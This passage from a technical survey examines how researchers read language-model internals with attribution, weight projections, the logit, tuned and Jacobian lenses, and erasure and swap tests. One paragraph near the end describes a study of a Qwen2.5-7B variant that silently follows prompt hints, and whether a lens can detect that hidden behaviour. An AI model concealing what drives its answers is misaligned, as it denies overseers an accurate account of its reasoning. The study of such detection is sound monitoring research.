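Direct logit attribution counts what a component adds to the stream, even if a later component removes it. Suppose an early head adds (1, 0) because a middle layer needs that information, and a later head adds (−1, 0) to remove it. Before normalisation, the first head contributes +2 to *Paris* and the second −2. A researcher who ranks components by contribution would put both near the top, although their contributions cancel out. If the second head cancels whatever the first adds, disabling the first also leaves their total contribution unchanged. Researchers have described this kind of memory clean-up in a four-layer model.

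Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of *Paris*, and a later head adds 1.5 only when the first head is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the logit by just 0.5. This drop measures how much the model depends on the head, whereas attribution gives the 2 that the head added in the actual run. Disabling 50 heads at once, as Gema and colleagues did, makes a backup head less likely to go unnoticed.

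*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents software that picks out the heads and neurons that matter for a particular prediction and lists the tokens each one raises and lowers. In the 125-million-parameter OPT, neurons in the feed-forward sublayer of layer 5 lower the score of the current input token. This fits the logit lens's tendency to return the input token when applied to the same model, since something has to lower that token's score before the output. In another example, a sentence about a war that began in 1732 needs an end date, and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 10 raises the scores of numbers greater than 32.

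### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A neuron in a feed-forward sublayer has two weight vectors, one that determines when it is active and one that determines what it adds. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these the key k_i and the value v_i, and write the sublayer's output as

FF(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i

where x is the input and f is the non-linear function. Many models also add a bias vector that is the same for every text, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in its version of the formula. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value enters the stream. The values are fixed weights, so W_U v_i ranks the vocabulary without any text. A positive coefficient changes the size of the scores but not their order.

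Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and, for each key, found the 25 text beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly. For every key, graduate students found at least one pattern that occurred in three or more of the 25. In layers 1 to 9 these were mostly surface patterns, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while higher layers had more keys for topics, such as television shows.

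The values were harder to match to the text. For each key, Geva and colleagues took the text that activated it most and checked whether the next token was the value's top token. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Some pairs fit well. For example, one value's top token is "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated its key most. Still, only a small minority of neurons have values that predict the next word. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may store information along different directions from those W_U reads.

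A single neuron also usually does not determine the sublayer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the combined output was not the top token of any single value.

### Themes in lists of tokens

People are good at finding a theme in a list of words, so a readable list is weak evidence unless a comparison shows how often meaningless vectors produce one. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They gave graduate students the top 30 tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, and asked them to identify any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 value favours "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another favours "which", "whom" and "whose".

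The students matched 55.1% of the tokens to a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. Random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones produced roughly two-fifths as many matches, 22.7% and 16%. The difference was larger for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens from real vectors in GPT-2 but only 4% of those from random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the patterns found for random vectors were all names.

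Combined outputs were much less readable than single values. After Geva and colleagues excluded patterns of common function words and punctuation, the students could match only 19.7% of the tokens for whole feed-forward outputs in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. Both figures are lower than those for random vectors. Applying W_U to a whole sublayer's output is therefore a poor way to learn what it does, even when its individual neurons are readable. These percentages may be underestimates, because the students saw the tokens without context and some patterns, such as villages near rivers, require outside knowledge.

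In the Wikipedia model, when a feed-forward sublayer changed the leading token, the new leader was rarely the sublayer's own top token. Geva and colleagues conjectured in the earlier paper that the sublayer vetoes the leader and lets another candidate through. In the 2022 paper, they tested this on the 24-layer GPT-2 by measuring how much each layer's ten largest weighted values contributed to a token's logit. When a token took the lead for good, these values contributed 1.3 each on average, and the largest contributed about 8.5. When a token lost the lead, the average was 0.1. So tokens usually lose the lead because others overtake them, which counts against the veto. The last two layers were an exception, where a few values sharply lowered the leading token's logit.

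If values promote concepts, raising their coefficients should change the text the model generates. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes searching GPT-2's values for ones that favour words such as "safe" and "thank", then set the coefficients of ten of them to 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. The edit made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of values also mattered, since using ten picked by an automatic toxicity rater lowered the share of toxic completions only to 52.7%.

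### Attention matrices as tables of word pairs

An attention head has two kinds of fixed weights, one for choosing positions and one, W_VO, for converting what it finds there into what it adds. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, turn both into tables with a row and a column for every token. In the table for W_VO, the entry for tokens a and b is

e_a W_VO e_b

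where e_a and e_b are the tokens' embeddings. In GPT-2, where the embedding table doubles as W_U, this is the amount by which the head raises the logit of b if it attends to a position that holds only the embedding of a.

Suppose a head's matrix swaps the two numbers in the toy model's states. When the head attends to *Paris*, whose embedding is (2, 0), it adds (0, 2) to the stream, which raises the logit of *London* by 4 and leaves that of *Paris* unchanged. The largest entries in this head's table are *Paris* → *London* and *London* → *Paris*. GPT-2's tables have about 2.5 billion entries per head, so researchers list only the largest.

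Dar and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and found some that link word pieces and others that link words by gender, geography or topic. They chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell from them what share of heads is readable. The tables also describe what a head does to plain embeddings, but a head in layer 20 receives states that 19 layers have already changed.

They leave out the normalisation, arguing that it changes a vector's size but not its direction. That isn't strictly true of GPT-2, whose LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and multiplies each number by its own learned amount. They report that projecting weights works well in practice without it, but they apply it to hidden states, which are more readable with it.

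Their comparison of separately trained models is better evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone interpreting lists of words. They took two versions of BERT trained from different random starting points and looked for the layers whose weights were most similar. After projection onto the shared vocabulary, each layer mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other model, whereas the matches between raw weights looked random. They also used the vocabulary to convert one GPT-2 model's hidden states into inputs for the last layers of another, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Without further training, 3 of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others didn't do clearly better than chance.

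### Singular vectors of the output matrix

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. A number called the singular value gives the strength of each piece. For a weight matrix inside the network, W_U can turn the output directions into words. Beren Millidge and Sid Black describe this approach in their 2022 post *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*.

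*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes W_U itself, whose output directions already have one score per token. The method takes five lines of code and doesn't run the model. Miyashita lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions, then measures how closely those tokens' rows in W_U point the same way, with 1 meaning identical directions.

| Model | Strongest singular value ÷ second | Average similarity over 30 directions | Tokens in the most coherent direction |
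|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.90 | 0.14 | Punctuation and words such as "the" and "for" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.82 | 0.39 | English words in the spelling used before 1800, with the long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.92 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

A high similarity score doesn't imply a shared meaning, as the Korean characters show. Miyashita takes the old spellings as a sign that Gemma's training data included many digitised historical books, which is plausible. Miyashita also found that instruction training caused almost no change in Gemma's directions. In Qwen, it shifted some directions from favouring brackets to favouring words in several languages. Other Qwen directions favoured offensive words both before and after, but the paper doesn't list the words, so readers can't judge them.

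Miyashita overstates the method by presenting it as showing what a model is most likely to output. W_U shows which tokens' scores rise together when the hidden state points in a given direction, but not how often it points that way. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves their product unchanged. Listing only the highest-scoring tokens therefore shows just one, arbitrary end of each direction.

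The objection about themes also applies to some of the interpretations. One direction in GPT-OSS-120B favours "auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that it encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That may be right, but Miyashita does not compare it with random directions, and a reader who looked hard enough could probably find a theme in many such lists.

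### Gradients as words

Training uses gradients to update a model's weights, and *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) decodes these gradients too. If a matrix turns an input x into an output, its gradient for one token position is the outer product of x and a second vector δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient matrix for a prompt of n tokens is therefore the sum of only n such products, and a researcher can decode their vectors one by one.

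At the last hidden state, δ has a simple form if one ignores the normalisation:

δ = Σ p(k) e_k − e_t

where p(k) is the model's probability for token k and t is the token that it should have predicted. Suppose the toy model gives *Paris* 0.05 and *London* 0.95, and the target is *Paris*. Then δ is 0.05 × (2, 0) + 0.95 × (0, 2) − (2, 0), or (−1.9, 1.9). Training subtracts a multiple of δ, which moves the state towards *Paris*. Applying W_U to δ gives −3.8 for *Paris* and 3.8 for *London*, so the target is at the bottom of the ranking, and that is where Katz and colleagues look for it.

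The residual stream carries this vector back to every layer. For the gradients that would make the smallest GPT-2 continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", that word and related ones such as "Macron" appeared at the bottom of the ranking in most layers. Some readouts in the lowest layers made less sense, as with ordinary hidden states.

In a feed-forward sublayer, one update therefore adds or subtracts copies of the current input in the first matrix, which holds the keys, and shifts the second matrix, which holds the values, towards the target token's embedding. To test this account, Katz and colleagues skipped the backward pass and added the product of the last token's input and the target's embedding directly to one value matrix in the largest GPT-2. On 1,000 facts, this edit changed the model's answer to the original prompt about as reliably as established editing methods. It carried over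 to paraphrases less well than ROME, the established method that did best on them, and affected unrelated prompts more.

This helps explain why projecting weights onto words works, at least in later layers. Training adds token embeddings to the weights, and projecting with W_U reveals them. But the experiments cover only single edits to a trained model with plain gradient descent, while real training takes many steps and also changes the embeddings.

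The account may also explain an earlier result that Dar and colleagues call curious. When they trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the weight changes in the feed-forward keys and three of the attention matrices decoded to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes in the feed-forward values and the attention output matrix, the two sets of weights that determine what enters the stream, did not. Their classifier had its own small output layer in place of W_U, so the gradients at the top were made of that layer's weights, not token embeddings.

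### Models trained to be readable

All these methods interpret models that nobody designed to be read. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) instead builds feed-forward units from pairs of features, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which is high only when both features are present. The other computes A × (1 − B), which is high when A is present and B is absent.

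Training has to push the numbers towards 0 or 1 to make the units decisive. The obvious penalty, the average of v(1 − v), is zero for a unit that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the text, but it is also zero for one stuck at 1. Oskin shows that for a unit with mean μ, the penalty equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance, so training can reduce it by moving the mean towards 0 or 1 without increasing the variance. With this penalty, units got stuck, and only 2% of the feed-forward detectors remained both decisive and responsive to the text. The share rose to 78% after Oskin added a second penalty for units whose variance was too low and let training set how far each unit used the new design. The model predicted text about as well as a conventional one, though Oskin tested only 125-million-parameter models, with one training run each.

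Even in this model, only 38.7% of the units had outputs that decoded to a recognisable category of words. This figure isn't comparable with the 37% for GPT-2, which counts tokens rather than units. It is thus much easier to tell when a unit is active than to name what it adds. Oskin finds that the concepts without names tend to be abstract and spread over many units.

The middle layers are hard to decode partly because of representational drift, the problem that motivated the tuned lens. This drift affects single components as well as whole states. Oskin notes that Sakarvadia and colleagues trained lenses for individual attention heads in 2023. In Oskin's model, a learned linear map raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

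Oskin also decoded what each sublayer adds as the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With plain W_U, related words appeared only in the last three of the 12 layers. With the tuned lens, "worst" appeared six layers earlier, and the output of a feed-forward sublayer two layers later decoded to "opposite". But Oskin read the plain version at the final position and the tuned version at whichever position gave the most relevant words. Some of the six-layer gain may therefore come from the choice of position, and a fair comparison would use the most relevant position for both methods.

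## Do the readouts show what the model actually uses?

A readout can be faithful to a model in three senses that are easy to confuse. It can correctly predict the model's output, show information that the hidden state contains, or show information that the later layers use to reach the answer.

A readout can predict the model's answer without showing what the model is using at that layer. In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model has to identify *Mars* in order to answer *red*. The tuned lens correctly ranks *red* first from 38% of the way through the network. Over the same layers, the Jacobian lens shows *color* first, then *Mars*, then *red*. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signals of what kind of word the answer will be, then gives the most likely word of that kind. If so, the state at 38% depth contains the information that the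 answer is a colour, but not that it is red.

Even if a later state contains *Mars*, the model may not need it to answer. If the model learned the question and its answer together during training, it could go straight to *red* and identify the planet as a by-product. A researcher can check by replacing the direction for *Mars* with the one for *Neptune*. If the answer changes to *blue*, the model was using the planet. If it stays *red*, the answer probably didn't depend on the planet, though the swap may have missed part of how the model stores it.

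A readout can even seem accurate without reflecting the prompt at all. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested a version of the Jacobian lens for the smallest GPT-2 that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the lens's matrices. This version ranked the model's own next token higher than the logit lens did at 7 of 11 layers, although the full version had done worse than the logit lens at all 11. But across 60 test prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas. The remaining entries belonged to outlier dimensions, and the lens scored well because common tokens are often a decent guess.

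### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

Several experiments have found information that a simple decoder can extract from a model but that has no effect on the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, yet patching those positions no longer changed the prediction. Presumably the model had already moved what it needed to the position where it answers. In the middle layers, patching the object positions flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

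The same problem arises with sequences of symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen process moves at random between states, and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. Sometimes the best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a running estimate of the unseen state. The language model's hidden states always contained pair statistics, meaning how likely each symbol is to follow the current one. But when the task required a running estimate, interventions suggested that the model used a richer representation instead.

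Information can also be present before the model can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows EleutherAI's Pythia models through training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output showed it. The probe and W_U read the state along different directions, and the model can express singular or plural only once those directions line up. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the W_U from training step 1,000 predicted the next token from step 256's hidden states 1.50 nats better than step 256's own W_U did. So a poor readout early in training is partly due to W_U lagging behind the hidden states.

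Davide and Collovà report a similar dissociation in Minerva-7B. They trained a probe on 640 prompts to distinguish true premises from false ones, and it reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32. They then erased the probe's direction while the model answered 25 prompts on which it had repeated a falsehood despite holding the true answer. This restored the true answer on none of the 25 prompts, whereas erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the false word restored it on 11. They conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply control over what the model says.

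The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The probe detects false premises, and erasing that signal should make the model less likely to correct them, so there was little reason to expect the erasure to restore true answers. Davide and Collovà also erased the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) handle the question more carefully in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, using small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly. Each input names a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. For example, the first relation might lead from A to B and the second from B to C. In one of their two designs, the logit lens identified the intermediate entity after every pass with 100% accuracy, even on inputs longer than those in training. They then replaced the state that held this entity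 with one from another example, and the model applied the original input's next relation to the other example's entity. This is good evidence that the model uses the state the lens read.

They also found that a state can stop being useful. After the model has followed a relation, the state at that relation's token changes. When the researchers replaced the earlier state with this later one, the model skipped the relation, and its accuracy at the fourteenth step was 9.4%. Adding one fixed vector to the later state restored accuracy to 93.8%. The input token was the same throughout, so the difference was whether the model could still act on it.

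### Testing the tuned lens by erasing directions

Belrose and colleagues designed two tests of whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. In both tests, they treat a feature as a direction in the hidden state.

Causal basis extraction finds the directions that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction v from a state, Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation, which sets the state's component along v to its average over a large sample of text. They measure the influence of v on the lens as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure.

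In the toy model with *Paris*, *London* and *the*, suppose that hidden states average (0.5, 0.6) and the current state is (2, 0.5). Erasing the first number gives (0.5, 0.5), and the output moves by 0.56 nats because *Paris* loses its lead over *London*. Erasing the second gives (2, 0.6), which moves the output by only 0.001 nats. For this state, the first direction is far more influential. The whole test has four steps:

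1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens at one layer, averaged over 131,072 tokens of text.
2. Search again among the directions perpendicular to those already found, and repeat until there is a full set. Because the search is imperfect, sort the set by influence at the end.
3. Run the model on new text. At the same layer, erase one of these directions at every position, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
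4. Measure how far the model's final output moves, and compare this with how far the lens's output moved when the same direction was missing.

At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects of erasing a direction on the lens's output and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

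The second test, stimulus-response alignment, measures whether changing a hidden state has similar effects on the lens's output and the model's. If an intervention doubles the probability that the lens gives to "dog", the model should also become more likely to produce "dog". Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced that part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text. They did this at one token position at a time and recorded how both outputs changed.

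They measured both changes as differences in log-probability, weighted so that rare tokens count little. They then computed a similarity score that ignores the size of the changes, where 1 means the lens and the model changed in the same direction and 0 means their changes were unrelated. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the similarity rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

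These tests rule out the worst case, in which the lens bases its predictions on features that the model ignores. But the lens and the model can use the same direction differently. The lens might use a direction that encodes "the answer is a colour" to guess *red*, while the model uses it to start working out which colour. Erasing the direction would damage both outputs. The tests compare only final outputs, so they can't detect a lens that reaches the right answer before the model has. The models were also tiny, and some of the agreement is expected because the lens and the model share the final normalisation and W_U.

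### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues tested for this problem with six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a particular concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover multi-step questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Every concept is a single token, and the researchers chose in advance one position where they would look for it. They counted a concept as found if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, then combined the results for many values of k into one score, which equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

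The same researchers also tested whether the model used the directions. They erased each lens's direction for the concept from the hidden state and recorded how much the output changed. They also swapped one concept's direction for another's and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They then compared each lens's readouts with the model's actual prediction of the next token.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
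|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unspoken concept | Best on all six sets | Slightly behind on multi-step questions and associations, far behind on the other four | Behind both, with almost nothing on associations and poetry |
| Effect of erasing the concept's direction (multi-step questions) | About twice as large as with the others | About half as large | About half as large |
| Swapping concepts changes the answer | Substantially more often, in three sizes of model | Less often | Less often |
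| Matching the next token | Worst through most of the network | In between | Best at every depth |

When the tuned lens fails, it tends to report the next token. On a protein sequence, it gave the next letter instead of the protein's function, and on poetry it gave blank space. In the poetry and association sets, the token after the chosen position is a line break or a full stop, so a lens that reports the next token has almost no chance of showing anything else. Its readouts did sometimes include the concepts, with *Mars* and *nine* ranked below the predicted output in some layers.

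*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains well why a fitted map, unlike a derivative, skips ahead to the results of later layers. A fitted map learns what usually ends up in the final state when the model represents a concept, including anything that later layers will work out from it. A derivative measures the effect of representing the concept very slightly more strongly, and that change is too small to trigger the later computation.

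For example, suppose m is 1 if the model has identified *Mars* and 0 otherwise. The residual stream carries m unchanged to the end, and a later feed-forward sublayer adds *red* whenever m is above 0.5. *Red* then appears at the end exactly when m is 1, so a fitted map learns to turn m into *red*. But the derivative of *red* with respect to m is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change in m never crosses 0.5, so the Jacobian lens shows only *Mars*. Real sublayers rarely switch this sharply, so in practice the two methods differ in degree.

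### How much the comparison can show

Gurnee and colleagues tested their Jacobian lens on prompts they wrote themselves. They also say they chose the six prompts in their side-by-side illustration to show the other lenses' weaknesses. They have published the prompts and code, so others can check the scores, but several choices still favour the Jacobian lens. All the concepts are single tokens, so the test avoids the lens's main limitation. A concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, with no penalty for the irrelevant words around it. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to predict the model's output, which it does better than the other two, so its poor score shows only that it is unsuited to finding unspoken steps.

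The erasure results also need some discounting. The Jacobian lens selects each direction by its average effect on the output, so erasing that direction should change the output more than erasing one chosen another way. The swap test is stronger evidence because the model must give the specific answer that goes with the new concept, so a large effect alone isn't enough to pass.

A separate experiment tests more directly whether the model uses the J-space, the part of a hidden state that a few of the lens's token directions can reproduce. For each of many concepts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the state just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item and name it. Swapping that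 item's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder, at the same strength, did so in 5%, and in none when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. The result is evidence that the J-space causally affects what the model reports, but it doesn't show that the model does all its reasoning there.

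The review also questions where the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from. Gurnee and colleagues describe their versions of the lens as fairly consistent, but the reviewer reads the same results as showing that versions limited to a single position only mildly beat the logit lens, and that most of the gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. The reviewer adds that the scoring may hide a real advantage in the middle layers, because a concept that first appears there usually persists to later layers, where the logit lens can also find it.

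The template lens averages hidden states from example passages instead of taking derivatives, yet it performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on 50 multi-step questions with single-token concepts. It was slightly better at finding the concept and slightly worse at swaps. This is another reason not to attach too much importance to the fitting method.

### Checks by other researchers

The GPT-2 test at the start of this section is sometimes a poor guide to the Jacobian lens because it measured how well the lens predicts the model's next token, not unspoken concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens performs worst at next-token prediction. In the GPT-2 test, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smallest model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up.

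The author found that the lens also did worse at predicting the tokens two to five places ahead, which is a more serious problem because its purpose is to show what a model is disposed to say later. On the larger model, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. The author fitted the lens on 30 sequences at first and 150 later, compared with Gurnee and colleagues' 1,000, though the extra text hardly changed the result. The tests also used GPT-2, a model on which the logit lens works unusually well.

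In Minerva, the answer depends on whether a researcher wants to read a concept or change the model's behaviour. In four replies, Davide and Collovà could read the true answer only with the Jacobian lens, but that is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). Below 35% of the network's depth, the Jacobian lens alone found six cases and the logit lens alone found four, which looks more like noise than an advantage for the Jacobian lens.

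The choice of lens made almost no difference to Davide and Collovà's interventions. When they erased the false word's direction, an automatic check found the true answer in 13 of the 25 replies with the Jacobian direction and 12 with the one from W_U. Nine of the regenerated replies were identical for both directions. They had fitted their Jacobian lens on only 100 sequences, but Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 were enough to beat the other lenses at finding concepts, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the similar results. A likelier reason is that Davide and Collovà intervened in later layers, where the two lenses agree fairly closely, at least in Claude.

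A commenter on the review tested whether the Jacobian lens's readouts could reveal hidden behaviour in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently follows hints in its prompts. On new cases, the lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that only looks at which words appear in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as a meaningful improvement. On control cases with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter counts as chance. This is one unreviewed test on one model, but few comparisons of lenses include a baseline this simple, and the small gain over it doesn't yet show that the lens is worth using as a detector.

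### Information that the model uses but the lenses don't show

A lens can also miss something the model uses, and this error matters more to anyone who wants to check that a model is *not* doing something. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens as Claude read the passage. When they asked what part of speech came next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. With tense, British spelling, tone and grammatical number too, the model used the property in both cases, but the lens showed its name only when the question called for it.

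A broader test uses function vectors. Researchers extract these from a model's activations on examples of a task, then add them to another run to make the model do that task. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Nadaf tested 72 combinations of tasks and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five of them, the vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, the tuned lens and a small trained probe all failed to decode the answer. Those cases are few, but they show that a vector can affect the output even when these methods can't read the answer.

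### What each readout supports

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes lenses as observational decoders that can't establish a causal mechanism by themselves. That is a sensible default. Readouts are good for finding hypotheses, but a claim about what the model uses requires an intervention.

| Observation | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned lens ranks the final answer first at some layer | The answer is predictable from this state | Whether the model has worked it out yet |
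| The logit lens ranks an unspoken concept highly in a late layer | The state contains something along the direction W_U reads for that word | Whether later layers use it |
| The Jacobian lens ranks an unspoken concept highly | The state contains something that, in typical contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or soon | Whether this particular answer depends on it |
| No lens shows the concept | Very little | Whether the model holds it in another form |
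| Swapping the concept gives the answer that goes with the new one | The model uses the concept, or something close to it, on this prompt | Whether it does so on other prompts or by other routes as well |

For the first three rows, it helps to check that the token doesn't also rank highly on unrelated prompts, since all the lenses do this with some tokens. The tuned lens is the best choice for finding out what a model is about to say. For the intermediate steps towards an answer, the Jacobian lens is better in the middle layers, but the logit lens takes less compute and is often good enough near the final layer.

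An intervention needs its own controls because almost any disturbance can change some answers. In Minerva, two control erasures corrected no answers, but erasing a random direction changed the wording of 7 of the 25 replies, and erasing the direction of the true word changed 12. If Davide and Collovà had counted every changed reply as a success, a random direction would have appeared to matter in more than a quarter of the cases.

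## Does a model refine one guess from layer to layer?

Nostalgebraist's grids seemed to show GPT-2 making a guess early and improving it layer by layer. According to the iterative-inference hypothesis, a precise and testable version of this idea, each layer changes the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The hypothesis came from image-recognition research several years before the logit lens.

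### From image networks to language models

In ResNets, image classifiers that have residual connections as transformers do, removing almost any block (a ResNet's equivalent of a layer) did little damage, and shuffling the blocks raised the error only gradually. In VGG, an image classifier without residual connections, removing any one of the 15 layers raised the error rate to about 90% on a ten-category task, which is no better than guessing. Many researchers had assumed that each layer of a deep network computes a new, more abstract representation from the one below. The VGG result fits that assumption, but the ResNet results do not.

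Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained this by proposing that the blocks within each stage of a ResNet all estimate the same features. The data change shape only between stages. They proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate and the rest correct it. If so, a block's values should differ from the stage's final values by zero on average, and the spread of the differences should shrink from block to block. In a 50-layer ResNet shown 5,000 images, the spread shrank in every stage, and the average difference was close to zero in three of the four. Greff and colleagues expected a jump to more abstract features between stages, so even in this early version of the idea, a network does not refine a single guess from start to finish.

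Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, linked refinement to the loss. Let loss(h) be the loss from applying the output layer directly to the state h, as the logit lens does. If F_j is what layer j adds, and g_j is the gradient of the loss at the state that layer j receives, then

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + Σ g_j · F_j

where the sum runs over all layers after l. The approximation is good when each addition is small. A layer that moves the state downhill, against the gradient, contributes a negative product. Training lowers the left-hand side and so favours negative products, but only the total has to be low. A layer could raise the loss if later layers more than made up for it, so the formula alone doesn't prove the hypothesis.

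In the toy model with *Paris*, *London* and *the*, suppose that *Paris* comes next. At the state after layer 1, (0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (−1.39, 0.77). Layer 2 adds (0.7, 0.5), so the dot product is −1.39 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.5, or −0.59. The loss falls by less than 0.59, from 0.97 to 0.61, because the dot product estimates the change accurately only when the addition is small. To compare layers, researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives their cosine similarity. It is −1 if the layer moves the state directly against the gradient and 0 if it moves the state at right angles to the gradient. Here it is −0.43.

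In ResNets, the cosine was negative at every block and most negative in the higher ones. But in two of the four networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and deleting them ruined the predictions. The higher blocks made small changes, which often corrected narrow misclassifications. The researchers concluded that lower blocks mostly build new representations and higher blocks mostly refine them.

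Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors of the same length rarely gave anything below −0.0006, so chance can't explain the result. Even a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along the gradient, and to a first approximation the rest has no effect on the loss. Pythia's layers reliably nudge the prediction in the right direction, but the test doesn't explain most of each update.

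### Deleting and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers make separate small corrections, a model should still work when one layer is removed or two neighbours are swapped. In the toy model, layer 2 adds (0.7, 0.5) and layer 3 adds (1.1, −0.3). Their sum is the same in either order, provided each layer adds the same vector whatever state it receives.

Belrose and colleagues deleted each of Pythia's 32 layers, one at a time. Deleting the first layer did serious damage, but deleting any other barely raised the loss. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports similar experiments on several GPT-2 and Pythia models. After one layer was deleted or two neighbours were swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swaps did less harm than deletions. Deleting or moving the first layer was again catastrophic. The researchers regard that layer as an extension of the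 embedding, without which the later layers receive states unlike any in training. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and this may have made its layers more redundant.

This robustness is consistent with iterative inference, but it could have other explanations. Residual connections create many short routes from input to output, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* suggests that the model combines these routes like votes, so losing one has little effect. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part, as in the Hydra effect. Neither explanation requires any layer to refine a guess from earlier layers.

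Results on ordinary text may also overstate how dispensable the layers are. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that in all the earlier studies, skipping and swapping layers hurt models much more on maths than on other tasks. In one of those studies, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but this harmed its maths.

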